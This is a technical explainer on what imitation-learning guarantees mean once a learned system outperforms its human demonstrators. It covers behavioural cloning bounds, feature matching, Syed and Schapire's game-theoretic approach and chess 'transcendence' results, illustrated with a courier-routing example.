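# Performance guarantees for systems that outperform their human demonstrators

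## What a guarantee relative to a demonstrator says

In imitation learning, a system learns a task from examples of someone doing it, such as a pilot flying a helicopter or a chess player's recorded games. Researchers use it when people can easily recognise good work but cannot easily write down a score for it. Many imitation learning methods come with a mathematical guarantee, usually that the trained system will do about as well as its human demonstrator, or no worse. This guarantee is useful while the system is worse than the demonstrator. Once the system is better, the guarantee no longer helps anyone tell an excellent system from a barely adequate one, because both satisfy it.

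The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) starts from a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states of the world, a set of actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and a reward, a number attached to each step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random with set probabilities. The value of a policy is the average total reward from following it, sometimes with later rewards counting for less. Cost is reward with the sign reversed, so lower is better. Researchers often write the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measured quantities such as travel time. The weights set how much each feature counts.

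The demonstrator is the person or policy whose behaviour the system learns from. Much of the literature uses the term "expert" instead, which should not be taken to mean that the demonstrator is perfect, though the mathematics often assumes this. Arora and Doshi describe the usual assumption that the observed agent follows an optimal policy. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) gives a reason to doubt it. Someone can drive very well in the recorded situations and badly in an emergency, and a learner will pick up both. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption and uses the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people facing hard decisions settle for what is acceptable. For example, a novice may be content to land a simulated lunar lander without crashing, even if the descent is slow and jerky.

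Three kinds of training recur in this field. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour, and a system can then train on that reward. Preference learning trains a system towards the outputs people favour when they compare or rate them. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a core part of how companies train chat assistants. Weak-to-strong training fits a capable model, the strong student, to labels from a less capable one, the weak supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as a laboratory stand-in for people supervising machines that outperform them.

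### The four parts of a guarantee

A guarantee about a learned policy has four parts, and two theorems that look alike can differ in all of them: the comparator, which is what the policy is compared with; the measure, which is the quantity compared; the assumptions; and the error term, which is the amount by which the result may fall short.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compares the system's expected total reward with that of the demonstrator's own policy. It assumes a finite set of states and independent recordings of whole episodes, and its error term shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of recordings. *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (Kitaoka, 2026) also proves a bound that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of observations, up to logarithmic factors, but it considers whether the system's solution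 is at least as good as each observed action in every component. Its error term is the probability that the learned weights fail to produce such a solution in a new situation. That probability doesn't measure how bad a failure would be, whereas Rajaraman and colleagues' error term does, because it is an amount of reward.

Kitaoka's guarantee depends heavily on its assumptions, which require a single set of weights whose unique best solution outperforms the person's action in practically every situation. If a person chooses a compromise that no feasible alternative improves on and that no set of weights makes optimal, there are no suitable weights for the search to find.

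Whether the demonstrator is assumed to be optimal can matter just as much. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) gives an example in which the expert takes one of two actions 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. The learner chooses actions by their estimated long-run reward, and under a relaxed condition on those estimates it has to treat every action the expert ever takes as equally good. It therefore takes the expert's rare action half the time, and its loss relative to the expert grows in proportion to the length of the task, even after infinitely many questions to the expert. If the expert were optimal, treating the actions alike would do no harm, because all the actions an optimal expert takes are equally good.

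### A courier example

Suppose a delivery firm scores trips on two features, minutes taken and hard brakings, and has recordings of three human trips. It is considering two trained systems, P and Q. The table also lists the best possible trip, which the firm does not know.

| Trip | Minutes | Hard brakings | Cost at 5 per braking | Cost at 10 per braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, 30 minutes | 30 | 4 | 50 | 70 |
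| Human, 40 minutes | 40 | 2 | 50 | 60 |
| Human, 50 minutes | 50 | 5 | 75 | 100 |
| Human average | 40 | 3.67 | 58.3 | 76.7 |
| System P | 28 | 2 | 38 | 48 |
| System Q | 20 | 6 | 50 | 80 |
| Best possible | 20 | 1 | 25 | 30 |

Each minute adds one unit to the penalty. If each hard braking adds five units, both systems beat the human average, but if it adds ten, Q does worse than the average with the same driving. Q falls behind at about 8.6 units per braking. Whether Q is better than the average courier therefore depends on a number that isn't in the recordings.

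The firm could try to work that number out from its couriers' trips. The 30-minute trip is ten minutes shorter than the 40-minute trip but has two more brakings. If both trips were open to both drivers, the faster driver acted as if the penalty for each braking were less than five units, and the slower driver as if it were more. The 50-minute trip is worse than the others on both features, so no penalty for braking explains it; that driver was tired or unlucky, or had a reason the firm did not record. Arora and Doshi describe the general difficulty that many rewards explain the same behaviour, including a reward of zero for everything. This reward ambiguity affects a guarantee because the guarantee bounds a measure of cost, and the bound is only as informative as the agreement about what that measure should be.

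### Shortfall and lead

Fix the price at five and the couriers' average falls 33.3 short of the best possible trip. P is 20.3 ahead of the couriers and 13 short of the best. Q is 8.3 ahead and 25 short. The arithmetic is the same for any system and any demonstrator:

system's shortfall = demonstrator's shortfall − system's lead over the demonstrator

or, in terms of value,

V(best) − V(system) = [V(best) − V(demonstrator)] − [V(system) − V(demonstrator)].

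It is trivial algebra, since the demonstrator's value cancels, but a guarantee relative to a demonstrator bounds only the last bracket. If a theorem shows that the system is at most 5 units worse than the couriers, its shortfall is at most 33.3 + 5 = 38.3, and any trip costing up to 63.3 satisfies the guarantee. P and Q both satisfy it, and so does a system that takes 58 minutes and brakes once.

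If a new tunnel made possible a ten-minute trip with no hard braking, P's lead over the couriers would still be 20.3, but its shortfall would rise from 13 to 28 and theirs from 33.3 to 48.3. Measuring P against the couriers would not reveal this change. Because nothing can beat the best possible trip, P's lead does show that the couriers fall at least 20.3 short of it, but it sets no upper limit on P's own shortfall.

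The terminology can obscure whether a guarantee is relative to the expert or to an optimal policy. Rajaraman and colleagues call the expert's value minus the learner's value the learner's "suboptimality", and they mark the expert's policy with a star, which Arora and Doshi reserve for the optimal policy. The two usages match if the expert is optimal. Otherwise, a learner can have zero suboptimality and still be far from optimal, and a learner that outperforms its expert has negative suboptimality.

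*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) bounds the system's shortfall against the best policy, using the error in the learned reward and the gap between the features the system accumulates and those the best policy would. If the demonstrator's shortfall is larger than that bound, the system must outperform the demonstrator, so the condition is easier to meet when the demonstrator is worse. For example, if a courier system is guaranteed to be within 15 units of the best possible trip, it is certain to beat drivers who are 33.3 units short but may well lose to a driver who is only 10 short.

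Applying the result, though, requires knowing how far the teacher falls short of optimal, which recordings of the teacher don't show. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), for example, presents a method that learns from an optimal expert and several lesser ones and assumes a known limit on how far each lesser expert falls below the optimal one. Tighter limits leave fewer rewards compatible with what all the experts did. A researcher can compute such a limit for a simulated task, and an engineer can perhaps estimate one for a well-understood industrial process, but nobody has one for most of the work people do.

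### Four meanings of "surpass"

Much of the confusion about systems that outperform people comes from what the systems are compared with. Brown and colleagues distinguish between exceeding the average return of the demonstrations and exceeding the return of the best one. In their results for the Atari game Beam Rider, the demonstrations averaged 1,524 points and the best scored 2,216. They also report results for generative adversarial imitation learning, a standard method that trains a policy until a second network cannot distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. It averaged 1,778 points, more than the average demonstration but less than the best.

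A single bad demonstration can also shift the average considerably. If the firm's records included one more trip, lasting 90 minutes with ten hard brakings, that trip would have a cost of 140 at five units per braking. The human average would rise from 58.3 to 78.8, and Q's lead would more than triple even though Q had not improved. Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) object to average-based criteria in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* because, when the quality of demonstrations varies widely, a system can match or beat their average and still compare badly with the good ones.

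The best demonstration is harder to shift by adding bad data. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use a similar benchmark. They say a model transcends only if it earns more reward than the best expert behind its training data. They judge experts by their average reward, whereas the best demonstration may be one lucky run. They trained chess models on games between players rated no higher than a set limit. Models limited to 1000 and to 1300 played at around 1500 when they nearly always chose the move to which they assigned the highest probability. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not get past 1500. A rating of 1500 therefore surpasses the experts in the first two training sets but not in the third. Among the couriers, Q at 50 ties with the best human trips when the penalty for each braking is five, so it surpasses the average but not the best.

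Under a single agreed cost, beating every demonstration is the same as beating the best one. Ziebart and colleagues use a stricter standard, which requires a system to be at least as good as a demonstration on every feature. Economists call this Pareto dominance. A system's superhuman percentile is the share of human demonstrations that it dominates in this way. P scores 100 per cent on the three original trips, though only just, since it ties with the 40-minute driver on brakings. Q scores zero because it had six hard brakings, more than any of the couriers.

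The stricter standard does not depend on the weights. P costs no more than any of the three human trips whatever weight the firm gives to braking, even if each driver had a different weight in mind. Perhaps the 40-minute driver was carrying glass and would have weighted each hard braking at ten. At that weight Q's trip costs 80 and the driver's own costs 60, so the driver would prefer their own trip even though Q beats the average at some other weight. Shah and colleagues make this objection to averages in general, arguing that a system that matches or beats the average satisfies demonstrators on average, but any particular demonstrator might still reject the result. *Superhuman Fairness* (Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart, 2023) applies the standard to automated decisions about people, where the features are the error rate and several measures of unequal treatment between groups. It uses this standard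 partly because people disagree about how to trade those measures against each other.

All of these comparators are records of what people did unaided or with whatever they had. A system might instead have to surpass what people could do with help, which depends heavily on what help they get. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that its diagnostic system scored 83 per cent on very hard published cases, against 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. A Korean news report, 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, adds that physicians without references scored 22 per cent, so textbooks and a web search raised the human score by 14 points. It also relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the physicians were internists and generalists, whereas hospitals give cases this difficult to specialists or teams, whose performance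 the comparison did not measure.

Help from another AI system complicates the comparison further. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who could chat with an unreliable language model did substantially better than either the model alone or they themselves did unaided. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tried to build on this with a stronger model, but its assisted groups showed no overall advantage. That model was already highly accurate, and the participants were unlikely to know anything relevant that it did not. A person with help can thus do much better than one model alone but no better than another. In the courier's case, a driver with a live traffic feed might manage 24 minutes and two hard brakings, at a cost of 34. P, which dominates every recorded trip, would cost four units more.

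## Why matching the expert says little above expert level

One standard matching guarantee applies when the learner takes the same actions as the demonstrator, and the other applies when its behaviour adds up to the same totals on the features that matter. Both limit how far the learner can fall behind the demonstrator and how far it can get ahead.

### Copying actions

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as ordinary prediction. Engineers record the situations a demonstrator met and the action taken in each, then train a model to predict the action from the situation. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out what a small rate of prediction error does to performance over a whole task. Suppose the task lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner would choose differently from the demonstrator in a fraction ε of the situations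 the demonstrator meets. In the form given by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the bound is

J(learner) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 100² × 0.001 = 10, out of a possible total of 100. Syed and Schapire use a version of the following argument in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*. It assumes that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. If the learner makes one error per thousand steps, at most 10 per cent of the demonstrator's 100-step episodes contain a step where the learner would have acted differently. In the rest, the learner does what the demonstrator does and incurs the same cost. In that 10 per cent, the learner at worst incurs a cost of 1 at every step,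 or 100 per episode, which adds at most 10 to its average cost over all episodes. T is squared because the learner can err at any of the T steps, and a single error can affect up to T steps.

The loss is usually smaller than the worst case. Rajaraman and colleagues describe a learner that errs independently at each step and never recovers, and with these numbers it loses about 4.9 on average. But Ross and Bagnell also found a problem where the loss reaches the full T²ε. In that problem, the learner goes wrong at the start of one episode in ten and loses 100 each time. If the task were 1,000 steps long, the same error rate would allow a loss of 1,000, the most any policy can lose, so the guarantee would rule nothing out.

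Ross and colleagues address this with an algorithm called DAgger. The learner acts, the demonstrator labels each situation the learner reached with the action they would have taken, and the learner retrains on all the labels so far. Suppose one wrong action, with the demonstrator taking over afterwards, never adds more than u to the total cost. Then the excess is at most uTε, with ε now measured on the learner's own situations. If u is 2, the example's excess falls from 10 to 0.2. Where mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T, in which case the bound does not improve.

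Rajaraman and colleagues showed that without some such assumption about recovery, no algorithm can avoid the T² growth in the worst case, even if it can query the demonstrator while it acts. Giving the algorithm an exact model of how actions change the situation reduces the growth to T^1.5 when the demonstrator does not randomise. Other theorists have since shown that training with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models, can remove the dependence on T when total reward stays within a fixed range.

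These improvements let the learner approach the demonstrator's performance with less data or over longer tasks, but the guarantees still compare it with the demonstrator's value. Sometimes the learner cannot even get close. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) points out that a robot whose body or information differs from its teacher's often cannot reproduce the teacher's actions, so more recordings will not reduce ε to zero.

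The copying bound looks one-sided, but it isn't. It holds for every cost between 0 and 1, so it also holds for the reversed cost, 1 minus the original, under which cheap steps become expensive. A policy's total under the reversed cost is T − J, and substituting that into the bound gives

J(learner) ≥ J(demonstrator) − T²ε.

A learner that errs once in a thousand steps over a 100-step task therefore cannot beat its demonstrator's cost by more than 10 either. If a learner's cost is 30 below the demonstrator's, T²ε must be at least 30, so the theorem also allows a cost 30 above the demonstrator's. In general, if a learner beats the demonstrator by G, the theorem cannot guarantee a cost less than G above the demonstrator's.

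### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from highway driving, where the right action depends on traffic that is different every time. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights w. For each policy π they define μ(π), the expected total of each feature over an episode, counting later steps for less. Then

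V(π) = w · μ(π),

V(learner) − V(demonstrator) = w · [μ(learner) − μ(demonstrator)].

If the two sets of totals are equal, the bracket is zero and so is the difference in value, whatever the weights. If the totals are within a distance ε of each other, and the absolute values of the weights add up to no more than 1, the values differ by at most ε. (Here ε is a distance between totals, no longer an error rate.) When ε is small, the learner can therefore be neither much worse nor much better than the demonstrator.

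The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains the best policy for those weights, and repeats until the margin is no more than ε. Whatever the true weights are, at least one of the resulting policies is no more than ε worse than the demonstrator, and it may be much better. Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer inspect the policies and pick one. This can produce a system that outperforms the demonstrator, but only because a person has judged the policies' quality, which the method was meant to make unnecessary.

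If nobody wants to choose a policy from the list, the algorithm picks one at random at the start of each episode, with probabilities that bring the average totals close to the demonstrator's. The two-sided bound applies here, and the result can be odd. The couriers averaged 40 minutes and 3.67 hard brakings. System P, with 28 minutes and two brakings, is better on both measures but does not match them. A system matches them perfectly if it makes the best possible trip half the time, with 20 minutes and one braking, and otherwise takes an hour and brakes hard 6.33 times on average. Its average weighted total of minutes and brakings equals theirs whatever weight each braking is given.

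Abbeel and Ng describe the demonstrator as trying to maximise the reward "without necessarily succeeding", and the proof doesn't require success. The totals therefore include the demonstrator's mistakes. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this problem as inherent in imitation. Some later methods keep the lower limit and drop the upper one by assuming that the designer knows which features are desirable.

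### Once the learner is ahead

An error rate measures how often a learner departs from its demonstrator, but not whether the departures help. Suppose a demonstrator's episodes last 100 steps. A quarter of them cost 100, a quarter cost nothing and half cost 10, for an average of 30. Learner A acts differently only at the first step of each episode that would have cost 100, and this reduces the cost to zero. Learner B acts differently only at the first step of each episode that would have cost nothing, and this raises the cost to 100. Both disagree with the demonstrator in 0.25 per cent of situations, so the copying bound gives both the same limit, 30 + 25 = 55, although learner A's average cost is 5 and learner B's is 55.

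The learner may also meet situations that the demonstrator never met. Rajaraman and colleagues observe that it then has no information about what the demonstrator would do or, unless it knows the environment's dynamics, about what its own actions will lead to, so it has to act arbitrarily. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020) describes how, on a highway, small errors or chance events in traffic take the simulated car into situations absent from the recordings, where it makes larger errors.

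A learner that is worse than the expert reaches situations the expert never faced only by mistake, and it does so less often as it makes fewer errors. Once a learner surpasses the expert, it may spend most of its time in such situations. For example, a strong chess player reaches positions that weak players never get into, and a courier system that uses a newly opened tunnel is on a road no courier has driven. The copying bound assigns these episodes the maximum loss, so it can't show which of two policies handles the tunnel better.

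Another weakness of feature matching is that the designer has to choose the features. Bhattacharyya and colleagues express the aim as finding a policy whose cost is no higher than the demonstrator's under every cost function in some class. The guarantee covers the true cost function only if it belongs to that class. The delivery firm scored minutes and hard brakings but not broken parcels, so a system could match the demonstrator on both totals while breaking more parcels.

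Abbeel and Ng's own result is less stark. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features plus a residual, the learner's extra shortfall is at most proportional to the residual's largest value. This bound is small when the residual is a slight preference for the middle lane, but large when it includes a broken parcel that matters more than the rest of the trip.

Widening the class of costs protects against omitting something that matters, but it also leaves the learner less room to improve on the demonstrator. Generative adversarial imitation learning widens the class by representing the cost with a neural network, so nobody has to list features by hand. If the class contains every possible cost, then whenever the learner takes some action in some situation more often than the demonstrator, one of those costs penalises only that action in that situation, and the learner does worse under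 it. The only policy that is never worse is one that gets into the same situations and takes the same actions as often as the demonstrator. A designer who wants the learner to do better than the demonstrator therefore has to rule some costs out.

### How an imitator can beat everyone it copied

A model that only imitates can still outperform every person in its training data. Zhang and colleagues trained chess models on games by players rated up to 1000 and 1300, and the models reached about 1500. They also proved when this is possible, assuming unlimited data and a set of experts who each contribute equally in every situation. But a model that learns this data perfectly reproduces the average of the experts' choices, so its reward is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best expert's.

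Whether a model outperforms its experts can depend on its temperature, a setting that controls how strongly it favours its most probable output. At a temperature of 1, the model picks outputs with the probabilities it learned. Near zero, it almost always picks the most probable one. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model beats its best expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always picking the most probable output beats that expert.

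For example, suppose that in one position each of ten players finds the best move 40 per cent of the time and otherwise picks evenly among six blunders, so that each blunder has a probability of 10 per cent. A model that samples from what it learned also plays the best move 40 per cent of the time, while a model that always takes the most probable move plays it every time. The low temperature in effect takes a vote among the players, in which their scattered errors cancel. But if all ten players chose the same blunder 60 per cent of the time, the low-temperature model would play that blunder every time and be worse than any of them.

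Zhang and colleagues proved that voting also works when all the votes come from a single expert who is usually right and errs at random, or from specialists who each play perfectly in their own part of the game and randomly elsewhere.

The copying bounds don't help here. In the example with scattered errors, the model that always finds the best move disagrees with its demonstrators 60 per cent of the time. Syed and Schapire's bound for demonstrators who randomise allows a shortfall of 2√ε × T² when each step is worth at most 1. At that rate of disagreement, the bound for a 40-move game is about 2,479, although the whole game is worth at most 40. Zhang and colleagues' theorem identifies when the model wins, but checking its condition requires knowing whether the majority is right, which can't be determined from the recordings alone.

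Zhang and colleagues trained networks with 50 million parameters on games from the online chess server Lichess. The networks received the moves as text, with no board, rules or ratings. Each then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three levels, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. For the model limited to players rated 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. Its estimated chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weaker players spoil reasonable games with a few serious blunders, and that different players blunder in different places.

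The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training data lacked diversity. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with random errors added, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player with random errors added. Moves did become less varied as the rating limit rose, in positions common enough to compare. This evidence is thin, because there were only three data sets and the comparison leaves out most middle-game positions, which occur only once. A limit on what a network of this size can learn from move text would also explain why none of the models got far past 1500. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as "just denoising of errors", with no evidence that the model finds solutions a human expert could not.

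*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, examines what else a pure imitator can do. The researchers invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places that no model could have seen before, and had simulated experts write about them. In the first experiment, each of 100 experts knew 20 per cent of the facts and made their own errors about the rest. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer, but stayed close to 20 per cent at a temperature of 1.

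Voting fails when people share a misconception, but a model can still do well if experts write most of the text on their own subjects. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90 per cent of the time in their own field and 20 per cent of the time in the other's. Each scores 55 per cent on a test split equally between the two fields. If the specialist wrote 80 per cent of the text on each subject, a model that simply samples from what it learned will score 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76 per cent. The model doesn't need a low temperature to do this, because Zhang and colleagues assumed in their impossibility result that experts contribute equally on every subject, and here they don't. In Abreu and colleagues' experiments, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only one per cent of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what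 they knew.

The hardest questions were those that no single expert could answer, because each required one fact from one expert and a second from another. A model with a billion parameters answered 34 per cent of these correctly, against 20 per cent for guessing from simple associations. Rephrasing the training text raised that to 37 per cent. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60 per cent correctly, though Abreu and colleagues note that this reduces the problem to looking up two facts that were each known to an expert.

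Pooling estimates can be less accurate than relying on the best contributor, even when the contributors are machines. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), groups of language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI discussed their estimates and reached a consensus. The mixed groups were more accurate than Anthropic's or OpenAI's models alone but less accurate than Google's. When one member is consistently better and the others share its biases, reaching a consensus moves the group's answer away from the best estimate and towards worse ones.

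### Paying a learner to depart from its demonstrator

A learner can also surpass its demonstrator by exploring. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Imitation Learning with Double Exploration (ILDE), which combines three training signals. An imitation reward, as in generative adversarial imitation learning, favours behaviour that resembles the demonstrator's. A curiosity reward favours events that a model trained on the demonstrations predicts badly, and a bonus favours situations that the learner has rarely visited.

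Zhao and colleagues tested ILDE on six Atari games. The demonstrator was a program that had trained on the game score for ten million steps, and the learner saw only about the first tenth of what a player does before losing a life. ILDE's average score was higher than the demonstrator's in all six games, and 5.33 times as high on average. Zhao and colleagues also removed the signals one at a time and tested imitation and curiosity alone.

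| Training signals | Games above the demonstrator | Average multiple of the demonstrator's score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1 of 6 | 0.37 |
| Imitation and rarity bonus | 2 of 6 | 0.64 |
| Imitation and curiosity | 4 of 6 | 3.50 |
| Curiosity | 5 of 6 | 4.87 |
| Curiosity and rarity bonus | 5 of 6 | 4.71 |
| All three | 6 of 6 | 5.33 |

Most of the learner's lead over the demonstrator comes from curiosity. Without the imitation reward, the learner still scored 4.71 times as much as the demonstrator, although it used the demonstrations to determine what counted as unfamiliar. The scores also vary widely between runs. In Qbert, where the learner's score was the largest multiple of the demonstrator's, the average was 70,566 with a standard deviation of 75,310. In Star Gunner, the lead was small compared with the spread.

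The paper's theorem concerns a different quantity. For each reward in an assumed class, it defines a loss,

loss = V(demonstrator) − V(learner) − λ × novelty,

where λ sets how much novelty counts. The theorem shows that over many episodes the learner's average loss approaches that of the policy with the best worst-case loss, apart from an error that depends on how representative the demonstrations are. It does not show that this policy scores more than the demonstrator. Since the demonstrator's own policy is one of the candidates, the best policy's worst-case loss can be no higher than the demonstrator's. If the true reward is in the class, rearranging gives

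V(demonstrator) − V(best policy) ≤ λ × (best policy's novelty − demonstrator's novelty).

If λ is 0.1 and a policy's episodes contain 50 more units of novelty than the demonstrator's, the policy can score up to five points less than the demonstrator and still be optimal under the theorem. The assumed class of rewards also contains the reverse of every reward in it, so the worst-case term penalises a lead of five points as much as a deficit of five. Only the novelty term gives the policy a reason to move away from the demonstrator's level, whether up or down.

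Zhao and colleagues present performance beyond the expert as a conjecture and say that their analysis does not directly apply to the version they tested. They explain that the method worked because it assumes the task rewards novelty. Atari games often do, since a player who survives longer sees new things and collects more points. The gains over curiosity alone were smaller on simulated robot tasks, and with a walking robot the two methods scored 998 and 997. A courier system trained this way would try unfamiliar streets, which might not get parcels delivered sooner.

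### The case for a floor

The best defence of matching guarantees is that they provide a floor on performance even when the reward is unknown. The copying bound holds for any cost between 0 and 1. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds even if their algorithm never recovers the demonstrator's weights. Syed and Schapire acknowledge that doing at least as well as the expert is a weaker goal than maximising reward, but argue that good demonstrations are usually available when good reward functions are not.

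The upper limit is also useful for some purposes. Bhattacharyya and colleagues wanted simulated traffic for testing self-driving cars. Simulated drivers who were safer than real ones would make the test too easy, so the model should be only as safe as human drivers.

The floor's usefulness depends on the demonstrator. Syed and Schapire say that if an expert is far from optimal, "we should question the decision to select her as an expert". A hospital with recordings of an excellent surgeon could reasonably accept a system that provably operates almost as well, without agreeing on a formula for good surgery. The floor is much less useful if the system gets better results by operating differently from the surgeon. Under the copying bound, the departures from the surgeon's technique that produced the system's lead also lower the floor by at least the size of that lead, so the hospital would need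 other evidence that the system won't do worse than the surgeon on the next patient.

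## Guarantees that hold for every plausible reward

A designer has to rule out some rewards to guarantee an improvement on the demonstrator, and ruling them out is often easy. Nobody wants hard braking, for example, so the courier firm can ignore any reward that favors it. A policy can sometimes beat the demonstrator under every reward that remains.

### A game against the worst weights

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), assume, as Abbeel and Ng did, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They also assume that the designer knows whether more of each feature is good or bad. The designer reverses the bad features, for example by rewarding the avoidance of hard braking, so that every weight is zero or positive. The weights sum to one but are otherwise unknown.

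They treat the problem as a game between two players. The learner picks a policy, which may be a random mixture of several. An adversary picks the weights that make this policy look worst in comparison with the expert. The game value v* is the largest lead over the expert that the learner can secure whatever the weights turn out to be:

v* = max over π of min over w of [w · μ(π) − w · μ(expert)].

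As in feature matching, μ lists the expected total of each feature. The adversary does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner's lead is smallest, since any other weights would average that lead with larger ones. A policy's guaranteed lead is therefore its smallest lead on any feature.

System P is 12 minutes faster than the average courier and brakes hard 1.67 fewer times. At any weights that sum to one, it beats the human average by at least 1.67. System Q is 20 minutes faster than the average courier but brakes hard 2.33 more times, so it has no such guarantee, and it scores below the average when the weight on minutes is below about 0.10. The best possible trip is 20 minutes faster than the average and has 2.67 fewer hard brakings, so v* is at least 2.67. These figures combine minutes and brakings, so changing the units would change their size but not whether they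 are above zero.

The game value v* is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it is the same whichever player moves first. If the adversary moves first, the learner sees the weights and can choose the best policy for them, which is at least as good as the expert's. The value is positive when some policy beats the expert on every feature. If the expert has the highest possible total on any one feature, no policy can beat the expert on that feature, so v* is zero.

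Improvement is provable only because the firm knows whether each feature is good or bad. If it were unsure about hard braking, Syed and Schapire's advice would be to include that feature twice, once with each sign. P's lead of 1.67 on brakings avoided would then also be a deficit of 1.67 on brakings made, and only a system that braked exactly as often as the couriers could avoid a deficit. If every feature appears with both signs, v* is zero and the learner has to reproduce all the expert's totals, as in feature matching.

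### The algorithm and its bound

Solving the game directly is usually impossible because there are too many policies. With two actions and 30 situations, there are already more than a billion deterministic ones. Syed and Schapire instead use a multiplicative-weights algorithm, which adjusts the feature weights over T rounds:

1. Give every feature the same weight.
2. Find the best policy for the reward with the current weights, using any standard planning method.
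3. Estimate this policy's total on each feature and subtract the expert's.
4. Multiply each feature's weight by a factor that is smaller where the policy's lead is larger, and rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
5. Return to step 2. After T rounds, output a policy that picks one of the T policies at random at the start of each episode.

The factor in step 4 is β raised to the power of the lead, after rescaling the lead to lie between 0 and 1. With k features, β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)).

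Suppose P and Q were the only systems available. At equal weights, Q's 20-minute lead outweighs its extra brakings, so the algorithm picks Q. Because Q is ahead on minutes and behind on brakings, the weight on minutes falls. Once that weight drops below a third, P becomes the better choice. P's lead is also larger on minutes than on brakings, so the weight on minutes keeps falling and the algorithm keeps choosing P. The final mixture still includes Q from the early rounds, but Q's share shrinks as T grows.

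With enough rounds and recordings, the resulting policy satisfies

V(learner) ≥ V(expert) + v* − ε

with high probability. The error ε covers the limited number of rounds and recordings, imperfect planning, recordings that stop early, and any part of the true reward that the features cannot express. Unlike feature matching, the bound has no upper side. It also grows slowly with the number of features. For example, suppose planning is perfect and ε is 30 per cent of the largest total any policy could collect. At 95 per cent confidence, three features require about 960 recordings and 500 rounds, and 30 features require about 1,420 recordings and 1,530 rounds.

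The bound proves improvement only if v* is larger than ε, and 30 per cent is a generous allowance. But an engineer with a simulator can estimate v* without knowing the true weights, because v* depends only on the expert's totals and what other policies could achieve. This makes the bound easier to apply than one that requires knowing how far the expert falls short of optimal.

Without a simulator, the engineer has to learn from the recordings how actions change the situation. Syed and Schapire sketch a version that does this and assumes that any action the expert rarely took leads to a dead state. With enough data the guarantee still holds, but the learner stays close to what the expert tried. A courier system trained this way would never use a tunnel that no courier had driven through.

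### What the driving experiment found

Syed and Schapire tested the algorithm in a simulator where a car drives through random traffic on a three-lane highway. The features were speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
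|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Feature matching, fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game, fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Feature matching, bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game, bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

Feature matching reproduced both experts' faults, while the game-playing learner improved on both. The theorem guarantees only one of these improvements. A policy could beat the bad expert on all three features, so v* was positive. The fast expert already drove at top speed and never left the road, so no policy could do better on those two features and v* was zero. The learner still halved the collisions, but a policy that copied the fast expert exactly would also have satisfied the guarantee.

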